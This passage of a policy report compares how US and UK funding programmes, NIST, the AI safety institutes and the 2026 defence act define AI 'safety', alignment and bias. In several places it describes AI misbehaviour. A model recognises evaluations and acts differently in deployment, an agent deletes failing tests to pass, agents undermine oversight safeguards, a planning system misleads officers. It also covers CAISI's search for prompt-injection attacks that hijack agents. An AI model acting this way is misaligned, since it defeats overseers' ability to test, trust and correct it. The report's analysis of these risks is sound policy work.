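The clearest case of federal money for research under the name of safety is a programme that the NSF announced before the plan came out. Its solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), appeared on 27 February 2023, so applicants did not depend on the plan's paragraph on long-term risks. Michael Littman of the NSF, who was also on the plan's writing team, described the programme to Federal News Network as an attempt to bring to software the safety principles that engineers learned from bridges and aeroplanes. He asked how to build software that remains safe as it adapts to new data.

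The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year. That is $10 million a year, roughly one per cent of what the Act authorised for AI research and education at the agency. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

The NSF ran the programme with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, whose employees could not take part in proposals. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total, and recorded it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The NSF's examples of systems that needed to be safe were in healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous vehicles. The partners could therefore fund the same research while describing its purpose differently.

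#### How the solicitation defined safety

The NSF gave an explicitly open-ended list of "notions of safety" rather than a single definition. The list included robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare but severe events, safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings and reliability when people make mistakes. Read alone, the list is about ordinary engineering faults.

In the introduction, the NSF went further and included "silent failures" among the behaviours that developers must prevent, giving "competently achieving unintended objectives" as an example. This describes misalignment well. A misaligned system may perform very well at the wrong task, so a test of general performance may not reveal the problem. The NSF also said that safety may require ways to inspect a model's internal logic, because testing from outside can miss unexpected behaviour.

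It excluded three kinds of work that a looser use of "safety" might have let in:

- applications of existing machine-learning methods that ignored safety characteristics such as robustness;
- projects that would make a system safer only by improving its standard performance, such as its accuracy;
- research on defending systems against adversaries.

The last exclusion follows the engineers' distinction between safety and security, although the Council put both in one chapter. The exclusion of accuracy research matters more for the dispute over alignment. A company can often claim that a more accurate model is safer, but the NSF's rule required teams to study safety directly.

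#### What applicants had to show

Each proposal had to identify the learning components in a system and state, in plain English, a notion of safety that the team could establish mathematically or by experiment. The team also had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, provide a technique for measuring how safe it was, and test that technique through simulation, prototyping and work with real systems. The NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked a required section.

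These rules limited alignment research in practice. A group could study how present models pursue the wrong goals, because it could run experiments on them. A purely theoretical project on systems more capable than any in existence would have struggled with the validation section, especially in the larger category, which required experiments on an actual system. The requirement to state precisely what safety meant was also difficult for alignment projects, because the hard part of alignment is often saying exactly what people want. The NSF reduced that difficulty by accepting evidence from experiments as well as proofs.

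#### What the awards studied

In announcing the awards, the NSF put its investment at $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting and management, counted 11 projects, an average of about $1 million each. Its examples include algorithms for safety-aware machine learning and two approaches to reinforcement learning. One approach is "distributional", meaning the system estimates the whole range of possible outcomes instead of only the average. This helps with rare accidents, because two actions can have the same average result even if only one occasionally ends in disaster.

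The other is "specification-guided", meaning that the designer states what the system must do more exactly than a simple numerical reward can. This is relevant to specification gaming because a better statement of the task leaves the system fewer loopholes to exploit, though it does not help if the designer specifies the wrong task.

Another NSF award supported by the partnership provides up to $400,000 for a project that tests its methods on small autonomous cars and in a simulator. These examples suggest that the programme mostly funded research on the safety of robots and other systems that act in the physical world, which fits Littman's comparison with bridges and aeroplanes. However, the sample is only a few project descriptions, and some of the methods may also apply to language models. The solicitation allowed alignment research, but these examples do not clearly show that the NSF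 funded any.

#### The research institutes

In 2025, the *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announced new institutes for foundational AI and for applications in fields such as health and education. AIP (2025), a physics organisation that reports on science policy, also expected new funding for the institutes. The Act requires safety work at its sector institutes but not at its cross-cutting ones, so whether an institute for foundational AI studies safety depends on the applicants and the NSF. The solicitation on safe systems offered much less money than an institute programme might, but it required every funded team to study safety.

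### New words since 2025

On 29 April 2025, under the second Trump administration, the office that coordinates federal computing research asked the public how the previous administration's 2023 plan "can be rewritten" to secure the US position as "the unrivaled world leader in AI". The new plan would cover the next three to five years, according to the notice with NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025).

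In July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) repeated the call for a new research plan. Its main term for the technical work closest to safety was "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability research tries to work out how a model reaches its output. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits people set, and robustness research looks at whether a system behaves correctly on unusual or hostile inputs.

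Officials used similar words in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), which asked agencies to emphasise the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems, along with adversarial robustness, resilience and security. The memo also asked for better ways to evaluate AI, for example its reliability and accuracy. Its passage on AI does not mention safety, ethics, bias or civil rights. Elsewhere, it criticised earlier research spending as weighed down by "woke ideology" and by initiatives on diversity, equity and inclusion.

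The 2025 budget guidance to agencies left out the word "safety", but its wording was more favorable to alignment research than that of the Council's 2023 plan. The plan had given long-term risks one paragraph and proposed no research on them, whereas "controllability" and "steerability" appeared near the start of what the 2025 guidance covered on AI. Researchers on discrimination lost more, because their subject had featured throughout a chapter of the plan and in much of the earlier memo.

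Still, Vought and Kratsios may not have been thinking about loss of control in the way alignment researchers do. A military commander also needs a drone to be controllable, and a company needs its customer-service model to be steerable. The words are broad enough to cover research on much more capable systems, but officials could meet them with research on products already on sale.

#### The guidance of 2026

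The emphasis did not last. In July 2026 Kratsios and Vought set priorities for the 2028 budget in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), without naming interpretability, controllability or AI safety as research subjects. They focused mainly on using AI to do science, and said agencies should treat the Genesis Mission as a "central R&D priority". The President launched that programme in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

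The 2026 memo does use the word "control", but in the older engineering sense. Kratsios and Vought listed the mathematics of optimisation and control, the control of complex systems such as spacecraft, and the "autonomous control" of large experiments, in which AI systems would propose hypotheses, run tests, interpret the results and start again. Someone would presumably have to make sure that such a system pursued the right hypothesis and did not simply find a way to score well, but the memo does not cover this.

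An alignment researcher could still try to use the memo to support a proposal. Kratsios and Vought wanted a larger share of money for foundational research, including mathematics and computer science, and preferred work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own". Methods for supervising very capable systems might qualify, because a company that paid for them would share the benefit with its competitors. But the memo also describes the Genesis Mission as an alternative to "crowding" areas of AI research where private capital is abundant. An official could turn down the proposal on the grounds that the leading AI companies already employ people to study alignment.

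A month later, control reappeared in an official document, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). An appendix of critical technologies lists twelve subfields under AI and autonomy. They include "Interpretability and control", "Adversarial robustness and AI security" and privacy-preserving machine learning, but not bias or fairness. The appendix's introduction describes the subfields as illustrative rather than a complete list, so bias is not formally excluded.

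The strategy also suggests that approaching or achieving AGI "could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats", in a discussion of technologies that might upset the balance of power. It proposes that the United States lead in the technology so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not catch the country by surprise. This is a concern about advanced AI, though mostly about who gets it first. The entry on interpretability and control comes closer to the question of whether the owners of an advanced system could control it.

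### Whether a new plan has appeared, and what money followed

No new national AI research plan seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The plan had not been released when NITRD published the public comments in June 2025, and neither the July 2026 memo nor the August 2026 strategy mentions a finished one. The Act requires an update at least every three years, so the next edition would have been due in May 2026.

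A different AI plan may come sooner. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) pointed out that OSTP still has to write a detailed strategy for AI, because the August document promised one for each critical technology. That would be a national security strategy, which the AI Initiative Act did not request. It might include more on interpretability and control, but it need not cover the ethical and societal issues that the Act lists for the research plan.

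Other work on the Action Plan has gone ahead. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Kratsios told a House committee in January 2026 that the plan had three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Research on interpretability and control was not among them.

Neither the 2025 memo nor the August strategy specifies an amount for such research. It is also early to look for one in actual spending, because the 2025 memo first applies to the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. The President's request for that year prioritised AI, quantum technology and critical minerals, but would have cut non-defence discretionary programmes by 10 per cent overall, according to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*. Civilian grants for AI safety would have to compete with other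 programmes for money from that smaller total.

Published budget figures are unlikely to show how much of the money goes to AI safety, let alone alignment, because federal data do not appear to separate out either. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* treats AI as one programme area, and agencies report their AI research under that heading. The White House also asks agencies to classify research as basic, applied or developmental, but these categories reflect how close a project is to a product, not which risk it addresses.

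To get a total, an analyst would have to read the individual awards and decide which ones count. The project with the small autonomous cars would count under the inclusive reading but probably not under the advanced-AI reading. Two analysts could easily get very different totals from the same list of grants.

### Two proposals, from the Act to the solicitation

Suppose two university teams want federal money. The first studies specification gaming. It gives software agents faulty programs to repair and checks the repairs with two sets of tests, only one of which the agents can see. If an agent passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, it has probably gamed the tests. The team wants to measure how often this happens and build a monitor that detects it.

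The second team studies bias in hiring. It compares how often a model rejects men and women with similar qualifications, and wants to develop a training method that keeps the difference in rejection rates below a fixed limit. The table shows how the two proposals fare at each stage.

| Document | Specification gaming | Hiring bias |
|---|---|---|
| The Act (2020) | Allowed, as trustworthy AI | Allowed, as trustworthy AI; "bias" also named |
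| National plan (2023) | Named in one paragraph | Covered at length |
| NSF solicitation (2023) | Clearly in scope | In scope only with the right design |
| Budget memo (September 2025) | Fits "controllability" | Not named |
| Budget memo (July 2026) | Not named | Not named |
| Security strategy (August 2026) | Fits "Interpretability and control" | Not named |

Under the Biden administration, the team on hiring bias had much stronger support in the national plan and the yearly priorities than the team on specification gaming did. But the NSF's solicitation, published before either document, suited the specification gaming team better. That team was studying systems that competently achieve unintended objectives, which is nearly the NSF's own wording. It could also state its safety property plainly (an agent should not pass the visible tests by means that fail the hidden ones) and check it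 on real agents.

The hiring team would have had more work to do to qualify, because the NSF didn't list fairness among its notions of safety or hiring among its fields of application, though both lists were open. A proposal that only made the model better at predicting good employees would have counted as accuracy research, which was out of scope. The team could have improved its chances by promising a guarantee, for example that the difference in rejection rates would stay below the limit even when the mix of applicants changed. The proposal would then have treated fairness as a question of reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which the NSF did list. Without such a guarantee, the team would have needed a different programme.

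Since 2025 the budget guidance has changed, but the Act's research provisions have remained the same and the administration has not yet replaced the plan. Neither team can apply to the old programme, because its last deadline was in January 2024 and the NSF has archived the solicitation. Both would have to find another specific programme, or apply to a general one and rely on the NSF's statutory criteria of intellectual merit and broader impacts. The first team could cite the 2025 memo and the 2026 strategy in its application, although neither document entitles it to a grant.

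Eligibility in this example depends mostly on the solicitation. Both projects could lawfully be funded throughout, and the national plan mentioned both, but whether a reviewer would read the proposal depended on a few paragraphs in which programme staff defined the scope. White House priorities matter mainly because they influence which solicitations an agency writes next.

The second team could also describe its work as measuring accuracy and reliability, which Vought and Kratsios did list in 2025. A model that rejects a woman and accepts an equally qualified man has made at least one mistake. After agencies ended grants over the views that recipients seemed to express on diversity, an applicant might well prefer that description, even if the experiments stayed the same.

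## NIST and the AI safety institutes

Programme staff at the NSF could decide what "safety" covered because Congress had not defined the word. In another part of the same defence act, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, to define it. The AI safety institutes that the United States and the United Kingdom set up in 2023 had no statute of their own, so governments could change the institutes' work and names without asking the legislature.

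### What Congress asked NIST to define

In section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to "establish common definitions and characterizations" for aspects of trustworthiness. Congress named twelve of these aspects, including safety, security, fairness, bias and ethics.

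Congress listed safety and bias separately, so NIST had good reason to treat them as different things. Because NIST had to address both, a narrow definition of safety would not remove bias from its AI Risk Management Framework.

The section does not limit safety to systems in use. One of NIST's tasks is to support a framework "for deploying" AI systems, but the framework must also help people develop them. NIST may support research on safety and robustness, including "control"; Congress used much the same words for the Department of Energy. NIST's director may add any other area he or she considers critical to trustworthy AI.

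This is close to the express delegation that the Supreme Court described in *Loper Bright*, so a judge would probably give NIST a lot of freedom over the definitions. But a judge is unlikely to have to rule on them, because nobody has a duty to follow a voluntary framework. Congress authorised about $391 million for the work between 2021 and 2025, without setting aside money for any of the twelve terms.

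### How NIST defined "safe"

NIST published the framework in January 2023. In one chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), it set out seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

Ethics is not one of the seven, although Congress had asked for a definition of it.

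NIST took its definition of "safe" from an international technical standard. A system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not lead to a state that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment". The Department of Homeland Security used the same definition in *Mitigating AI Risk*, its guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure, and added that safety involves reducing the possibility of unexpected harms as well as the probability of expected ones.

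#### A biased credit model

A bank's lending model, trained on its past decisions, might reject applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same income and repayment record. The model is probably safe under NIST's definition, because a refused loan can do serious harm but does not normally endanger the applicant's life, health or existing property. A lawyer might stretch "property" to cover a borrower who lost a home after the model steered them into a more expensive loan, but that reading wouldn't cover most refusals.

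NIST deals with this model under fairness instead. It describes three kinds of bias, and the bank could have all of them. Systemic bias would come from past discrimination in the lending records, and statistical bias from having too few examples of some kinds of applicants. Human-cognitive bias would arise if loan officers trusted the score because a computer produced it. Another chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), lists threats to civil liberties and rights among the harms an organisation should manage.

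The framework covers the credit model, but not under the word "safe". The national research plan of May 2023 listed bias among "safety and security concerns". The bank therefore has a safety problem under the plan but not under the framework, although both are federal documents from the same year.

#### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose a developer tests whether a model will help someone break into a computer network. The model recognises the test and refuses, but agrees to the same request once it is on sale. It counts as safe if the "defined conditions" are those of the test, but not if they include ordinary use and its help endangers somebody's property. The definition doesn't specify who sets the conditions, and a developer who doesn't know that the model can recognise a test may see no need to extend them beyond the test.

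Deception alone does not make a system unsafe under this definition, because the definition is about outcomes. A model that cheats on a translation test endangers nobody, but it would fall short of being valid and reliable, because a score obtained by cheating is not objective evidence that the model can do its job.

NIST's practical advice covers loss of control better than the definition does. It recommends real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality", however capable they are. *Framing Risk* advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks. NIST also warns that people can game measurements and that opaque systems are hard to measure.

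Yet NIST also tells developers to take cues from safety work in transport and healthcare. A brake or a drug does not usually behave differently because someone is testing it, though Volkswagen's engineers designed emissions software that did. Much of the experience from those fields will not help with a model that has learned to tell a test from real use.

NIST's use of "safe" doesn't quite match any of the three readings of the word. It excludes most discrimination but can cover both ordinary accidents and loss of control. The framework as a whole is much closer to the inclusive reading, because "trustworthy" also covers discrimination.

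A law that adopts NIST's whole framework includes fairness, but one that copies only the definition of "safe" would probably leave out the bank's credit model. State legislatures increasingly refer developers and deployers to voluntary frameworks such as NIST's, as Fryc points out in *Incentives or Obligations?*. A bill from Representative Lieu (2026) would require federal agencies to use NIST's framework.

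### Executive Order 14110 and the US AI Safety Institute

President Biden used a broader phrase in the title of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, which refers to the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order dealt with both harms from systems in use, such as models that assess credit, and the alignment of advanced AI, such as models that deceive people.

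Biden encouraged financial and housing regulators to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for disparities affecting protected groups. He also defined a class of powerful "dual-use foundation models" that could seriously threaten security or public safety, for example by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies developing the largest models had to report on their training and the results of their safety tests.

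The order still had separate sections for safety and civil rights, but its definition of red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for a system's flaws, covered both. Those flaws included discriminatory outputs and undesirable behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

NIST was more cautious when it carried out its part of the order. In July 2024 it published a generative AI supplement to its framework, partly to fulfil the order, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The supplement covers twelve risks, among them harmful bias and access to information about chemical and biological weapons. It expressly leaves out speculative risks possible in more advanced systems. It has no separate heading for the evasion of human control, which the President had named as a danger.

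The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after Biden signed the order. The institute worked mainly on advanced models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to demand access to a model or block its release.

### The revocation and the new name

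President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" through the order. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House argued that the order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". Developers' reporting duties lapsed, but NIST's framework survived because Congress had required it by law.

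In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to support American companies while still checking for security risks.

The complaint about regulation applies more to the reporting duties than to the institute, which tested models only with their developers' agreement. Critics worried more about the loss of work on discrimination. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from what it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had added the reduction of "ideological bias". One researcher told the magazine that the change could leave ordinary users exposed to discriminatory systems.

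The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from the framework. None of these appear in the definition of "safe", so the change need not affect the deceptive model. It is more likely to affect the credit model, because NIST currently explains fairness in terms of "equality and equity".

The law limits how much NIST can cut. Section 278h-1 still requires common definitions of fairness and bias, and requires NIST to support standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. NIST can change how it explains fairness, but a framework that no longer defined bias at all would omit something Congress ordered. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work, and the online edition still has a notice that a revision is in progress.

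### What CAISI tests in 2026

In the same presentation, the centre listed five areas of focus. Two are about getting people in the United States and abroad to adopt American AI. The other three are tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include safety or discrimination.

The centre measures what models can do in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also tests them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Its agreements with leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release, and waive the usual terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' safeguards.

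Much of CAISI's work on agents concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It then built a system that searches for strong attacks by repeatedly varying them and keeping the most effective, and that measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. The centre argues that ordinary security tests often make models look more robust against an adaptive attacker than they are. Engineers would class this work as security because someone intends the harm. The first experiments date from January 2025, when the centre still had "Safety" in its name.

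CAISI does test for one kind of bias. The Action Plan asked it to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", and one of CAISI's publications concerns DeepSeek models that advance the party's narratives. "Alignment" here means agreement with a political position, so a model could have this bias and still do what its developers intended.

CAISI's research on how agents try to raise their scores on standard evaluations by cheating, as the agent that deleted failing tests did, is much closer to alignment in the technical sense. The Action Plan also proposed a programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency together with CAISI and the NSF. The White House argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

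By October 2026 the centre was working directly on a form of loss of control. It and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which agents act without instruction and undermine rules or safeguards meant to preserve human oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, and confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. They apply to training and evaluation, so a developer could use them before releasing a model to customers.

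MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a two-part update that NIST is also considering for its general guidance on computer incidents. The first part would cover cybersecurity, and the second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Except for misuse, this is roughly the engineers' division between security and safety. The bank's credit model might count as malfunctioning, although the bank could reply that the model reproduced past lending decisions as designed.

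The Wilson Center found in August 2026 that CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with the UK institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. But it found no public evidence yet of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

### "Super intelligence" and the missing statute

The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, arguing that the older term no longer reflected what the technology could do. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating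 era of Super Intelligence’* described the change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

Trump defined "super intelligence" as whatever the AI Initiative Act already counts as artificial intelligence, according to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*. In a new federal report, the term therefore covers a bank's credit model as well as advanced AI. Hammond uses it much more narrowly in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a post for an American think tank, reserving it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and contrasting these with spam filters and chess engines. A reader who applied Hammond's definition to a NIST document would wrongly conclude that the document applied only to the most capable systems.

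Statutes still use the term "AI" for now. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the President's science adviser has 60 days from the order to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Congress would have to pass any change to the statutory definition.

Congress does not seem to have established the centre by statute under any of its names. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, while a House committee favoured a bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Neither bill passed. The House bill's name left out the word "safety" a year before Lutnick did, although reliability research can include much of the same work.

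CAISI can still rely on section 278h-1, which lets NIST support research on safety, robustness and control. Its testing therefore has a legal basis, but nothing in the section requires CAISI to exist or to test for loss of control. South Korea, by contrast, provides for its AI safety institute in its AI statute.

### The UK institute and its alignment money

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute planned to evaluate dangerous capabilities, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

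Kyle said that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would protect people from those who might use AI against them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. Birtwistle seems to be right on this point. The institute had always concentrated on advanced models, but its original plans covered effects on society, which left room for work on bias.

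A defender of the change could answer that other bodies already deal with discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 forbids a British bank from discriminating against borrowers, whether an employee or a model makes the decision. A small group of specialists in advanced models may be more useful on risks that no other regulator knows how to test. This division of work is reasonable for a model that one bank builds for itself, but less convincing for a general-purpose model that hundreds of lenders and employers use. A bias in that model could affect all their applicants, and the regulators of those businesses don't normally test it before release.

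The institute began to fund more alignment research after it changed its name, though the new name might have suggested that it would drop this work too. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of £15 million, with partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund was worth about $20 million, as much as the NSF had originally planned for its whole programme on safe systems. By February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects.

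The fund is explicitly for alignment, so applicants working on it do not have to argue that their work counts as "safety". A researcher on credit discrimination would have to look elsewhere for funding. The UK institute therefore follows something close to the advanced-AI reading, although the word "security" in its name usually means protection from attackers. Some of its money for alignment comes from companies whose models it tests, which lets it fund more work but gives those companies a stake in one of its programmes.

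The United Kingdom has no general AI statute defining the institute's remit. In a 2023 white paper, the previous government asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. These included "safety, security and robustness" and, separately, fairness, so the policy distinguished bias from safety much as NIST did. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, the newly elected government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such act has followed.

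Companies therefore give the institute access to their models by agreement. Ministers can also change what it studies by announcement, as Kyle did with bias, and a successor could end funding for new alignment projects the same way.

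## The US defence authorisation act for 2026

The defence act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, by the count of Basumallik and colleagues. It deals with current and future AI in separate sections, neither of which contains the word "safety". Under section 1533, the Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War) has to assess the AI models it already uses or may buy. Under section 1535, a committee of senior officers and officials has to plan for advanced AI that nobody has built yet, including AGI.

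### Assessing the models in use

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to form a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer. The team must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The framework must include performance standards, documentation of how developers built a model, test procedures, security requirements and "compliance with ethical principles". The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of the use, so a model that drafts routine emails could face lighter tests than one that suggests targets.

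Congress didn't specify which ethical principles it meant. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, takes the phrase to mean the department's own principles for AI. Under the five principles the department adopted in 2020, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means that staff try to minimise unintended bias. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

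If that interpretation is right, "ethical" in section 1533 covers both a biased hiring model and an agent that deletes failing tests. But the principles are only policy, so a later Secretary could rewrite them, which would probably change what the framework has to check.

The department must assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. A major system has at least 500 users in the department each year and affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Congress listed human resources management among the qualifying functions, so a model that helps decide whom to promote could be included. If the model favoured men, assessors could object on ethical grounds or treat the bias as poor performance, although Congress did not mention bias or fairness in the section.

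The definition leaves out systems that the department uses only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and that the excluded ones may be the hardest to monitor. For example, an experimental agent that twenty specialists use to plan cyber operations would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, though the department could still apply the framework to it voluntarily.

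### Planning for more advanced systems

Subsection (d) of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists the committee's duties. The first is to write a policy on the evaluation, adoption, governance and "risk mitigation" of systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". By contrast, Congress mentioned AGI in the AI Initiative Act only as a subject for outside advisers.

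The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, such as AI agents, new kinds of chip and methods borrowed from cognitive science. Congress cut forecasting from the NSF's list of possible research areas in 2020, but the 2026 act requires it. The committee has to assess adversaries' progress, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop ways to defend against their use of advanced AI. It must also study how putting advanced or general-purpose AI into military networks would affect commanders.

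The remaining duty, a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, comes closest to alignment. The strategy must set out "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that prevent misuse and maintain appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". The committee must also assess how far people could override the AI, estimate the money, staff and infrastructure needed, and set measurable goals.

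In section 1535, "ethical" therefore concerns whether people still make the decisions when they use a very capable system, whereas in the NSF's part of the 2020 Act it mostly concerned how scientists conduct research. A specialist in the control of advanced AI could cite section 1535's wording more easily than a specialist in fairness.

The requirement for "appropriate" human decision-making need not mean that a person approves each action. The department's directive on autonomous weapons has a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an analyst cited by Basumallik and colleagues, a commander can satisfy the directive by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon, which then operates on its own. The committee could interpret its own instructions the same way.

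#### Override and alignment

Section 1535 does not use the word "alignment", and being able to override a system is not the same as aligning it, because an override helps only with faults that somebody notices. For example, a future planning system might learn in training that it scores better when officers accept its plans, and so understate the losses they should expect. An officer could stop the system at any time but would see no reason to.

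The committee could still deal with this problem, since research on detecting deception would fit under "technical guardrails" and a misleading planning system is clearly a risk to mitigate. But it could also meet its duty by requiring an officer to sign every plan, which would do nothing about the understated losses.

#### Where the line falls

Congress did not define AGI in section 1535. DefenseScoop's news report *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people's cognitive abilities "across any task". An earlier bill's definition required this only for most cognitive tasks. A system that matched people at nearly all office work but could not plan a long project would therefore be AGI under the earlier bill's definition but not under IBM's. The choice of definition matters less because the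 committee has to consider systems that only approach AGI and systems more advanced than any in existence.

The word "existing" is also a problem because it changes what the committee's first duty covers each time a company releases a more capable model. The strategy, which is not limited to existing systems, covers "advanced or general purpose" AI. That could include a chatbot that soldiers already use and that the department must also assess under section 1533.

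The two sections show that a drafter can treat present and more advanced systems separately, even if the two groups overlap. But Congress divided them by how advanced the system is, not by the kind of harm. The agent that deletes failing tests falls mainly under section 1533 because it already exists, though its fault is an alignment failure. A future system that discriminated would count as a risk under section 1535. Someone who wanted to reserve money for research on alignment or on bias could not simply copy this division.

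Congress did use "safety" elsewhere in the act, which requires intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI for "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency" and four other qualities. The quoted provision doesn't explain any of them. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls such criteria general and subjective, and argues that their effect depends on whether agencies turn them into concrete specifications. He contrasts them with 2024 guidance from the Biden White House, which named risks such as unlawful discrimination. Fairness is a separate item here, as it is in the list that Congress gave NIST, so "safety" probably doesn't include discrimination, but it could include loss of control.

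### What changed from the Senate bill

Section 1535 closely follows *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on 31 July 2025. Both texts set the same dates for creating the committee, reporting to Congress and closing the committee down. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
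| Definition of AGI | AI that could match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Policy on the risks of future systems | None | Required |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For adopting, governing and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI |
| Guardrails | "Ethical and policy" | "Technical" added, with human decision-making and misuse named |
| Human override | Not mentioned | Assessment required |
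| Resources | Included new funding methods, such as loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |

The enacted text has more about keeping people in control than the bill did, though the change of name might suggest that Congress had lost interest in AGI. Rounds had asked mainly how the department could obtain AGI and defend against an adversary who had it. The only guardrails he mentioned were "ethical and policy" ones, and he didn't state their purpose. Congress added risk mitigation, technical guardrails and human override, which matter more to an alignment researcher than the name does.

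The final version also gives the committee more freedom. It can choose its own definition of AGI, and it could spend most of its time on general-purpose models that companies already sell, whereas the bill would have required it to concentrate on AGI.

### What the committee has done

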